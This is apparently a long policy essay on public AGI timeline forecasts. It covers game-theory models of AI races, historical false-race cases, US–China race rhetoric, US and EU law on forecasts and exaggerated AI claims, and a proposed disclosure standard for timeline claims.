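When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to make it pointless for the other team to try to overtake it. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that leads by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks while strong teams are careful. A weak team that takes risks wins only if the other team is also weak, which at high µ is less likely than the two teams being close in capability.

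Armstrong and colleagues therefore warn that information about capabilities can be dangerous, though less so when there is less enmity between teams. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. They also found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, which matters if early dates attract new competitors. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, then with µ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

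In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its model has two states and a number, *m*, for how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows, any lead comes closer to guaranteeing a win, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

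Public information here leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they discover they are close. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. So they would usually want rivals to know each other's capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would want secrecy in most races between bitter enemies. In both papers, states or teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own.

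The disagreement depends on how decisive winning a race to AGI would be, which nobody knows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some writers who think the first to build superintelligence could take over the world and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive. If so, a confident early forecast would make them less careful. The paper's example is the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending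 heavily and working in secret. But it had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the haste and secrecy by itself.

Both models fix each team's capability from the start, so neither covers spending. They also assume that whatever the teams learn about each other is true, while a public AGI date may be mistaken or exaggerated. Historical cases are a better guide to races that began with false beliefs.

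### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions when American experts wrongly thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy. The second concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

| | German atomic bomb | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans believed | Germany was probably ahead and might soon have a bomb | The Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960–61, perhaps by 1959 |
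| What was true | Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 | In 1961 it had four, and the United States had about forty |
| What the United States did | Spent 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project in the peak year | Built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965 |

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start a bomb programme because they feared Hitler would build a bomb first. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

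The German decision is the clearest evidence in either case that an expected date affects spending. German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war. The distant date helped keep Germany out of the race, though shortages of materials and workers also contributed. The estimate was private, however, and the Americans didn't hear of it in time.

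During the missile gap, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. US Air Force intelligence already believed something similar, and the Americans sped up their missile production. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to discourage rivals could likewise cause them to speed up.

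Belfield estimates that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that belief in a missile gap brought ICBMs forward by around five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. There is better evidence that the programmes continued after the mistakes came to light. Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, and he was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for that reason. The United States kept adding missiles after its own intelligence had disproved the gap. If AGI forecasts start a similar programme, correcting them later may not stop it.

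One of Belfield's readers accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and that the consequences would have been so terrible that even a small chance justified a great effort. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), a shorter version of his argument, concludes that better intelligence would have helped. It also warns that AI may be harder to judge than missiles because a country can easily fake progress in software.

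Another reader pointed out that Belfield had focused on cases in which Americans overestimated an enemy. The United States also underestimated the Soviet Union, which it expected to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after the war. Belfield replied that he had wanted to tell a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to find out which mistake was more common.

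### Is China racing?

Talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody is racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. In later work, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the US–China race largely a fiction. In his view, the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another.

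Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose writer co-wrote the 2026 paper it is based on, gives the evidence about China. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan commits only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Both focus more on spreading AI through the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

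A secret programme like the Manhattan Project wouldn't appear in a published strategy. But a serious state programme would need to concentrate a great deal of computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. American executives had by then been giving early dates in public for years, and those dates don't seem to have started a race with China yet.

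American race talk may still have made Chinese officials less cautious. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but it describes how a mistaken belief in a race could become true.

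### Early dates in Washington

American alarm about Chinese AI began in 2017, when China set 2030 as its target date for becoming a world leader in AI. The goal had little to do with AGI, but people in the US defence and technology industries took it as the start of a contest. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

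Others have since used the prospect of AGI to ask for money. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, argued that the free world's survival depended on reaching it first and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy companies. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The US government has not set up such a programme. Belsunces Gonçalves sees the $500 billion Stargate project as a product of the same story, but doesn't show that its investors would have spent less without that story.

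Companies also use the race to argue for lighter rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI opposed copyright restrictions on training data because, it said, they would hurt America's chances against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language about national security and global competition in several large companies' advice to the government. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

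Many of these arguments don't depend on an early date. In 2018, when few people expected AGI soon, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under President Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration he advised was still determined to win the race, which it understood as getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Officials who think this way would have little reason to change course even if every forecaster moved their AGI predictions back to 2050.

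Early dates seem to have mattered more under President Biden. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT came out, key officials grew worried that AGI was near, and the idea that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance became popular in policy circles. The officials mainly responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips to slow it down. The administration had announced broad restrictions a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the later alarm can't explain how the policy began, though earlier worries about AGI may have contributed. Here, belief in an early date led a government to hold back a rival, which could either reduce the pressure on American companies to cut corners or convince China that it has to race.

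### Experiments on race talk

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* used a survey experiment to test whether messages about an AI race change what Americans want. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to use AI for the good of all. A control group read none of these messages.

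The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. Musk's warning led to 27% less agreement with more military spending on AI, while Hawking's had little effect. Support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and many people wanted both.

These results are mildly reassuring about race talk, but the researchers told everyone, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They could therefore measure the effect of extra messages, but not the effect of the idea of a race itself. None of the messages varied the date of AGI either.

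More recent polls also suggest that the public is not especially eager to put the race ahead of safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broad support for staying ahead. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Voters don't decide how fast a company trains its next model, so these polls are better evidence of which laws would be popular than of how laboratories behave.

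### Money, working products and calls to slow down

AI companies have good reasons to spend more even if nobody mentions AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have so many paying customers that they need data centres just to serve them. Rendall and colleagues point out that better AI itself attracts more investment. A rival's new model is much stronger evidence of its progress than its chief executive's predicted date for AGI, because other companies can test the model.

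People can also use a race argument to justify a decision they have already made. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said R1 showed that the president had been right to revoke it. That may have been a good argument for the decision, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for it, since Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign.

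Early dates also support calls to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and said it would favour a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the company had filed confidentially for a share sale the week before, and that some observers suspected hype. When METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, AP (2026) reported the finding under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. Eli Lifland and his colleagues also asked for a pause after publishing their forecast for 2027.

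The six-month delay shows why Anthropic's condition makes sense. If the rival stops for the same six months, it can't overtake the laboratory in that time, so testing raises the laboratory's chance of safe success from 80% to 90% whether the rival is two years away or ten. An early date makes it riskier to slow down alone but doesn't change the benefit of slowing down together. Whether early dates lead to haste or restraint may therefore depend on whether companies and governments think they can reach an agreement and check that others keep it.

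In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train new models unless it was sure in advance that its safeguards were good enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop while competitors pressed ahead. This is the most direct evidence that beliefs about rivals reduce caution at an AI company, although a company that wanted to drop a restrictive promise for other reasons might give the same explanation. Kaplan was also talking about what competitors were already doing, which he could see without relying on a forecast.

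### Telling cause from correlation

AI spending probably rises as forecast dates for AGI get earlier, but that correlation wouldn't prove that the forecasts caused the spending. When a much better model comes out, forecasters predict earlier dates and investors buy more chips, and both would do so even if they never spoke to each other. Spending also affects forecasts, because larger data centres give forecasters reason to expect faster progress.

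Studying forecasts that changed when AI itself did not would help show whether talk of early dates speeds up the race. Around the turn of 2026, for example, newspapers exaggerated how far Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. If public dates drive spending, companies that announced plans soon afterwards should have spent slightly less than one would expect from their revenue and earlier plans. But companies plan data centres years ahead and one forecaster's date is a small influence, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

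An experiment could separate the effect of the date from the effect of a rival. Researchers could give legislative staff the same description of today's AI and randomly tell them that experts expect AGI around 2030 or around 2045. Each person would also be randomly assigned to read about either the Chinese companies that want AGI or the Chinese government's plans to spread ordinary AI. They would then say how much they supported subsidies, mandatory safety tests and a joint pause, though their answers would show opinions rather than actual budget decisions. If the earlier date increased support for subsidies only among people who had read about the Chinese companies, the date would matter mainly because people feared a rival. If it also increased support for a joint pause, early dates would not only favour racing.

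Internal records would be better evidence of why companies and governments acted. A memo written before a decision could show whether a company bought chips because it expected a rival to reach AGI by 2028, because customers were waiting, or both. Historians can trace the missile gap because the US government eventually released its secret estimates, but most comparable records about AI belong to private companies.

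## What the law already requires of statements about future AI

A court can order a private company to hand over internal records only after someone brings a claim that the law recognises. US law has no special rule for AGI forecasts, so people who feel misled by one have to rely on general rules against deception, which differ greatly by audience. Suppose a chatbot company states, "We expect AGI within three years," in the S-1 for its first public share sale, on its customer subscription page, and in a letter to a government department.

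### When an opinion counts as false

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

A forecast is an opinion, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains when an opinion can break this rule. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it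 proves wrong. In the Court's example, a chief executive says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor now sells one with higher resolution. She has made a false statement of fact, but she would not have done so if she had said only that she believed the televisions had the highest resolution.

So investors would have no claim against the invented company merely because three years had passed without AGI. They would have a much stronger claim if its executives had privately expected AGI in ten years, because anyone who gives an opinion also asserts that they hold it, and that assertion would be false. The executives would still escape liability under section 11 if AGI did arrive within three years, because the Court thought an insincere opinion that turned out to be correct was unlikely to harm anyone.

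The company could also be liable for a false statement of fact used to support a sincere forecast. For example, it might write that it expects AGI within three years "because our latest model already does most of our research unaided" when the model does not.

The hardest cases concern what the company left out. According to the Court, an investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry. An investor who reads a three-year forecast for AGI might assume that somebody had analysed the question. If the chief executive had picked the number on a hunch, or had ignored his forecasting team, which put the chance at 15%, leaving that out could make the forecast misleading even though he believed it.

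The company wouldn't have to mention every researcher who disagreed, since reasonable investors don't expect all the evidence to point one way. According to the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2015), an investor who sues over an omission "must identify particular (and material) facts" about the basis for the opinion. The investor usually has to do this before seeing the company's files. The pension funds knew that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned about a particular contract. Someone suing over an AGI date would probably need a whistleblower, or an outside evaluator who had seen the private figures, as METR had at Anthropic.

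She also can't put off suing until she sees whether AGI arrives. Nobody can bring a section 11 claim more than three years after the shares were offered to the public, which is also when the forecast period ends.

Companies can reduce their risk of being sued by phrasing claims as opinions rather than facts. The study *Fact and Opinion* found that when companies' disclosures became more factual, their share prices tended to rise, but they were more likely to face a securities lawsuit in later years. The reverse was true of companies that added opinion. This suggests that investors already give somewhat less weight to statements that begin with "we believe". An AI company also has a legal reason to leave AGI undefined, because a precise milestone is easier to check, and courts often dismiss vague optimism as *puffery*, sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

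### The protection for forecasts

In 1995, the US Congress gave companies extra protection against private lawsuits over their predictions. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* lets a company that already files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defeat such a suit in two main ways. The company can show that it labelled the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. It also wins if the investor fails to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false.

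Because only one of these conditions is needed, a company could in theory knowingly give a false date and still be protected by good warnings. Some appeals courts have read the law this way, but others have been reluctant to call a warning meaningful when the speaker knows the forecast is false. The SEC can sue either way, because the protection covers only private suits.

The invented sentence might not qualify as a forward-looking statement. The legal definition covers financial projections and management's plans for the company's own products, along with the assumptions behind them. "We expect to build AGI within three years" easily fits this definition, but "We expect AGI within three years" could be a prediction about a rival. The company would then have to argue that its own plans depended on that prediction.

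The same law does not require companies to update their forecasts. If the company's estimate lengthened from three years to eight, it could leave the old forecast on its website without breaking this particular rule, much as Anthropic left its 2025 post unchanged.

None of this protection applies to forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. A parallel provision for suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has the same exclusion. Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and its registration statement took effect that day (Anthropic, 2026). The company couldn't have used the statutory protection for an AGI date in that document. Now that it is listed, it could use the protection if it gave the same date on an ordinary earnings call, which would make it harder for shareholders to sue.

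The exclusion gives companies a strong reason to say nothing. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that it suppresses nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in first offerings, and that this harms reasonable investors. "Gun-jumping" rules also restrict what companies preparing to go public may say before investors receive the official offering document. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome changes to these rules. A chief executive who has talked about AGI for years and suddenly stops may therefore be following his lawyers' advice, so his silence is poor evidence that he has changed his mind or is tailoring his message.

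The SEC could narrow the exclusion by rule. Its main proposal on share offerings so far would instead make it easier for companies that are already public to sell more shares and communicate about the sale (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, 2026, *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*).

### What a warning has to contain

A company going public can still rely on *bespeaks caution*, a doctrine that judges developed. Under it, a forecast might not count as misleading if it comes with adequate warnings. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use the doctrine too, but that it doesn't protect a forecaster who intended to deceive investors.

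"Actual results may differ" would do little to protect the invented company. A better warning would state that the estimate assumed a certain supply of chips, that current training methods might stop improving, and that the company's own forecasters disagreed by many years. A long list of risks isn't enough if it omits the ones that could make the estimate wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlights the warning about existential risk in Anthropic's S-1, but that warning wouldn't help a shareholder judge whether a three-year forecast was too early.

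Warnings also don't excuse a false description of the present. If the company warned that progress "might" slow down when progress had already slowed, the warning itself could be misleading.

### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

Investors have been suing more often over what companies say about AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) counts seven such securities cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Government agencies have brought cases too, often under the label "AI washing". The table lists some of the better-known cases.

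| Target | What it claimed | What the agency alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | AI used clients' data to choose investments | It lacked the AI abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | Order, no fine |
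| Founder of the shopping app Nate (prosecutors and SEC, 2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | Workers abroad completed them by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges |
| DoNotPay (Federal Trade Commission, 2024) | It sold a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a lawyer | $193,000 settlement |

All of these claims were about what a product could already do. An investigator can count how many orders a machine took unaided, but can't yet check a forecast that a company will have AGI in three years. The penalties for the two advisers were also tiny compared with what a leading AI company could gain from an exciting forecast. The founder of Nate, who had raised more than $42 million, could face a much heavier penalty.

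Tesla is a closer comparison, because Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted when its cars would drive themselves. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit accusing Tesla of exaggerating its self-driving technology, partly because the law protected some of the statements as forecasts. In August 2025, another judge in the same court allowed groups of California customers to sue together over similar promises. Their case relies heavily on Tesla's 2016 claim that its new cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The ruling didn't decide who was right, but it suggests that a company takes a greater legal risk when it describes its current product than when it predicts a date.

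Shareholders may also find it harder to get a public hearing. According to Manifest, the SEC now lets companies that go public require shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration.

### Customers and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions about a product. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, and even a literally true claim can be deceptive.

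Under its policy, the FTC treats opinions much as the Supreme Court later did in *Omnicare*. It can act against an opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis, or if consumers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

How the law treated a forecast on the invented company's subscription page would depend a lot on the words around it. If the company invited people there to pay for three years in advance so that they would "have AGI when it arrives", the forecast would be part of the sale, and the FTC could ask what evidence the company had. If the chief executive gave the same date in a lecture on the future of work, it would be hard to show that the forecast affected anyone's choice of chatbot.

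The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute, though many states' consumer laws let them sue.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating possible consumer protection violations by Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and according to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Nothing reported so far suggests that the agency is examining forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Public statements about safety would be a more natural target, since the agency could compare them with the companies' records from the time.

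### What a company may tell the government

Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law applies to most dealings with the executive branch, so it could cover the invented company's letter to a department. It applies more narrowly to statements to Congress, mainly covering administrative paperwork and committee investigations. False testimony under oath can also be perjury.

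Both offences require a prosecutor to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the speaker knew the statement was false. For a forecast, that means proving what he privately expected. An email that read "we all know it's ten years, but tell them three" might be enough, but ordinary disagreement among the staff would not be.

A misleading selection of true statements is even harder to punish. In a bankruptcy hearing in the 1960s, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction in 1973 because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have asked again. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of taking more than thirty years could tell a senator that "it may take decades", and it would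 be up to the senator to ask for her median.

The First Amendment also protects lobbying, through the right to petition the government. In 1961, the Supreme Court refused to punish railroads under antitrust law for a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation. Lobbyists must disclose their clients, their spending and the issues they work on, but nobody checks whether their predictions are sincere. Giving officials that job would be dangerous. An administration that disliked a forecast could investigate the forecaster, and people with alarming but honest views would be most at risk.

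### Forecasts that regulators ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring an AGI forecast. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, into tiers. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of years or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

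A statement such as "We expect AGI within three years" would not satisfy this clause, because it gives no risk tier, probability or reasons. A company could also comply without mentioning AGI. But the estimate the clause requires is a written forecast of dangerous capabilities by people with access to the company's internal results, and outsiders rarely get such forecasts.

The company must send the safety framework containing the estimate to the EU's AI Office without redactions. The public may see only a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive details. An investor or an American senator therefore has no right to see the full version. If a company told the AI Office that the next tier was five years away while its chief executive was promising AGI in two, the office could notice the discrepancy, though the company might answer that these were different milestones.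 The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to its requests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It doesn't require them to give any dates. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The invented sentence probably falls outside this rule because it doesn't mention risk, but "We expect AGI within three years, and our models can't cause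 a catastrophe before then" would fall within it.

None of the main federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described by Transformer, would matter most for statements about future AI because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might then learn what the staff expected, even without a duty to forecast.

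### Who is protected

Buyers in a first public offering have the best legal protection. They can sue under section 11 without proving intent, and the company can't use the statutory protection for forecasts. The threat of such suits mostly leads companies to leave forecasts out of the prospectus, so these investors are protected from a bad AGI date partly because they are unlikely to be given one. People who buy shares privately, as OpenAI's investors have, can't use section 11. They can sue for fraud, but must show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

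Customers have the next strongest legal protection if the forecast helped to sell them something. A criminal law protects federal officials, though it does little about statements that are true but misleading. But officials can ask follow-up questions, and a congressional committee can subpoena documents.

The general public has the least protection. A student might leave university because a chief executive said on a podcast that AGI was three years away. Because she bought neither shares nor a subscription, she would struggle to find any law under which to sue, even if he had lied. If his company is listed on a stock exchange, she gets some indirect protection from the rules against securities fraud, which apply to what he says on the podcast because shareholders may hear it too.

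## Proposed standards for public timeline claims

The student who left university because a chief executive said AGI was three years away would have benefited more from a better forecast than from a law that let her sue. She might have stayed if he had defined AGI and said he saw a 20% chance of it arriving by then. Podcast guests don't have to add such details, but companies could promise to give them and journalists could ask for them.

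### What to state

| Item | What the speaker gives | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A definition, and who will judge whether AI has met it | Changing the definition to claim success or deny failure |
| Probabilities | The chance of reaching it by each of at least three dates | Choosing whichever year suits the listener |
| Conditions | What the forecast assumes, and how it would change otherwise | Blaming a miss on an assumption nobody had heard of |
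| Basis | The main methods, and how far the forecasters disagree | Passing off a hunch as analysis |
| Undisclosed evidence | How far secret evidence moved the numbers, and who has checked it | Hinting at secret results to win trust |
| Last revision | The date of the current numbers | Leaving up a forecast the speaker has abandoned |
| Earlier forecasts | Previous numbers, including failures | Quietly moving the deadline every year |
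| Financial interest | What the speaker gains if people believe the date | Posing as a disinterested expert |

Someone other than the speaker needs to judge whether the milestone has been reached. The milestone may also need to be split into several. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several kinds of capability instead of one threshold, because an AI system can be an expert programmer and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. A speaker could therefore give one set of dates for automated AI research and another for automated office work.

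A forecast's conditions should appear in the same sentence as its date, because people who repeat the forecast are then less likely to drop them. When Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, repeated the AI Futures Project's November forecast for 2027, he kept the condition that nobody deliberately slows development.

Financial interests are easy to miss. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results, according to Sarma and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues also disclose that their own study was mostly drafted by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Those companies have a large stake in what people believe about AGI.

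The standard should also require a company to give every audience the same milestone, dates and probabilities, in private pitches as well as in speeches. The company may explain its forecast differently to schoolchildren and to bankers, and it may show a regulator confidential test results. When there is time for only one figure, it should use the same figure everywhere. If the confidential results would convince a regulator that the published probability is too low, the company should already have raised that probability.

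### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose the head of an invented laboratory says in December 2026, "We've never been closer to AGI, and the next few years will change everything." The first half is true of almost any laboratory that is making progress, and the second half can hardly fail. A version that follows the table might read:

1. By AGI we mean an AI system that can do 90% of the tasks in each of 50 listed remote jobs as well as a typical professional, at no greater cost. An independent panel will test candidates every year.
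2. We give this a 20% chance by the end of 2029, 40% by the end of 2032 and 65% by the end of 2040.
3. These figures assume that no government or agreement between companies slows development for a year or more. We think there is a 20% chance of such a slowdown by 2032, in which case our figure for that year would be 25%.
4. We extended trends in the length of task that AI can complete, then adjusted the result by judgment. Our twelve forecasters' medians run from 2029 to 2048.
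5. Unpublished test results raised our figure for 2032 from 33% to 40%. An outside evaluator has seen them and agrees that they point that way.
6. We last changed these numbers on 1 December 2026 and will review them every three months.
7. In June we gave 35% for 2032. In 2023 our chief executive said AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, and by this definition it did not.
8. We are raising money this year, and everyone who worked on this forecast owns shares in the company.

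A reader can now work out the overall chance of AGI by the end of 2032, which is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 25%, or 37%. The student can see that the laboratory thinks AGI will probably not arrive before she graduates.

All this is too long to recite on a podcast. METR (2025) describes a sensible approach to this problem in its own research. It tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper, because otherwise people who know less about the work will write the short versions. The laboratory's one-sentence version could be: "We think there's a 40% chance that AI can do most remote jobs by the end of 2032, unless somebody slows development."

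A dishonest laboratory could still fill in every line with numbers it doesn't believe. But it would have to invent a whole set of numbers and keep repeating them, and an internal forecast or a former employee could then contradict a specific one.

### What people have already proposed

Few published proposals deal directly with dates. The closest comes from experts quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, who want companies to share their forecasts, test results and survey data, and to publish detailed projections of risk for the coming months and years. Outsiders could use a predicted date to check a company's plans, as Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, did with Anthropic. Its chief executive was predicting AGI in 2026, and Stein-Perlman noted that the company had no plan for reaching the level of security AGI would require by then.

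The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues, which is also directly about AGI forecasts, lists three gaps besides the lack of resolved forecasts. Companies quickly outgrow or game the tests that measure progress. Outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest models can do. Few people have independently checked the most influential forecasting models, which usually come from a single team or person.

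They recommend clearer disclosure of funding, open code and data where feasible, and forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also recommend forecasts of what would happen under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether she can change it. Most of this advice is for governments, funders and research groups, so the list above adapts it for individual speakers.

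Other proposals concern risk more than timing. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests that each company name specific, verifiable observations that would make it consider stopping. As a simpler first step, a reader proposed a web page giving the leadership's own probabilities. His made-up example included a 3% chance that the company's AI would kill more than a billion people within five years. Such a page could easily include dates for AGI as well.

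Another reader worried that the first company to publish such a page would lose customers to rivals that kept quiet. A third replied that Dario Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI ending civilisation at around 25% without obvious harm to Anthropic's business. Companies could also publish on the same day, although coordinating might raise antitrust problems.

Experts seem to favor this kind of openness in principle. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts, 51 of whom replied, about 50 things AGI companies might do, including publishing their views on AGI risk. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that none of the respondents disagreed that companies should publish their strategies for aligning AI. But agreeing with a survey statement commits respondents to nothing, and companies could publish both their risk views and their alignment strategies without giving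 a date for AGI.

METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), METR also asked the US government to measure how far the leading companies had automated their research and to prepare to require reports of very large training runs. This information would help anyone estimating a date for AGI, though the requests don't cover such dates.

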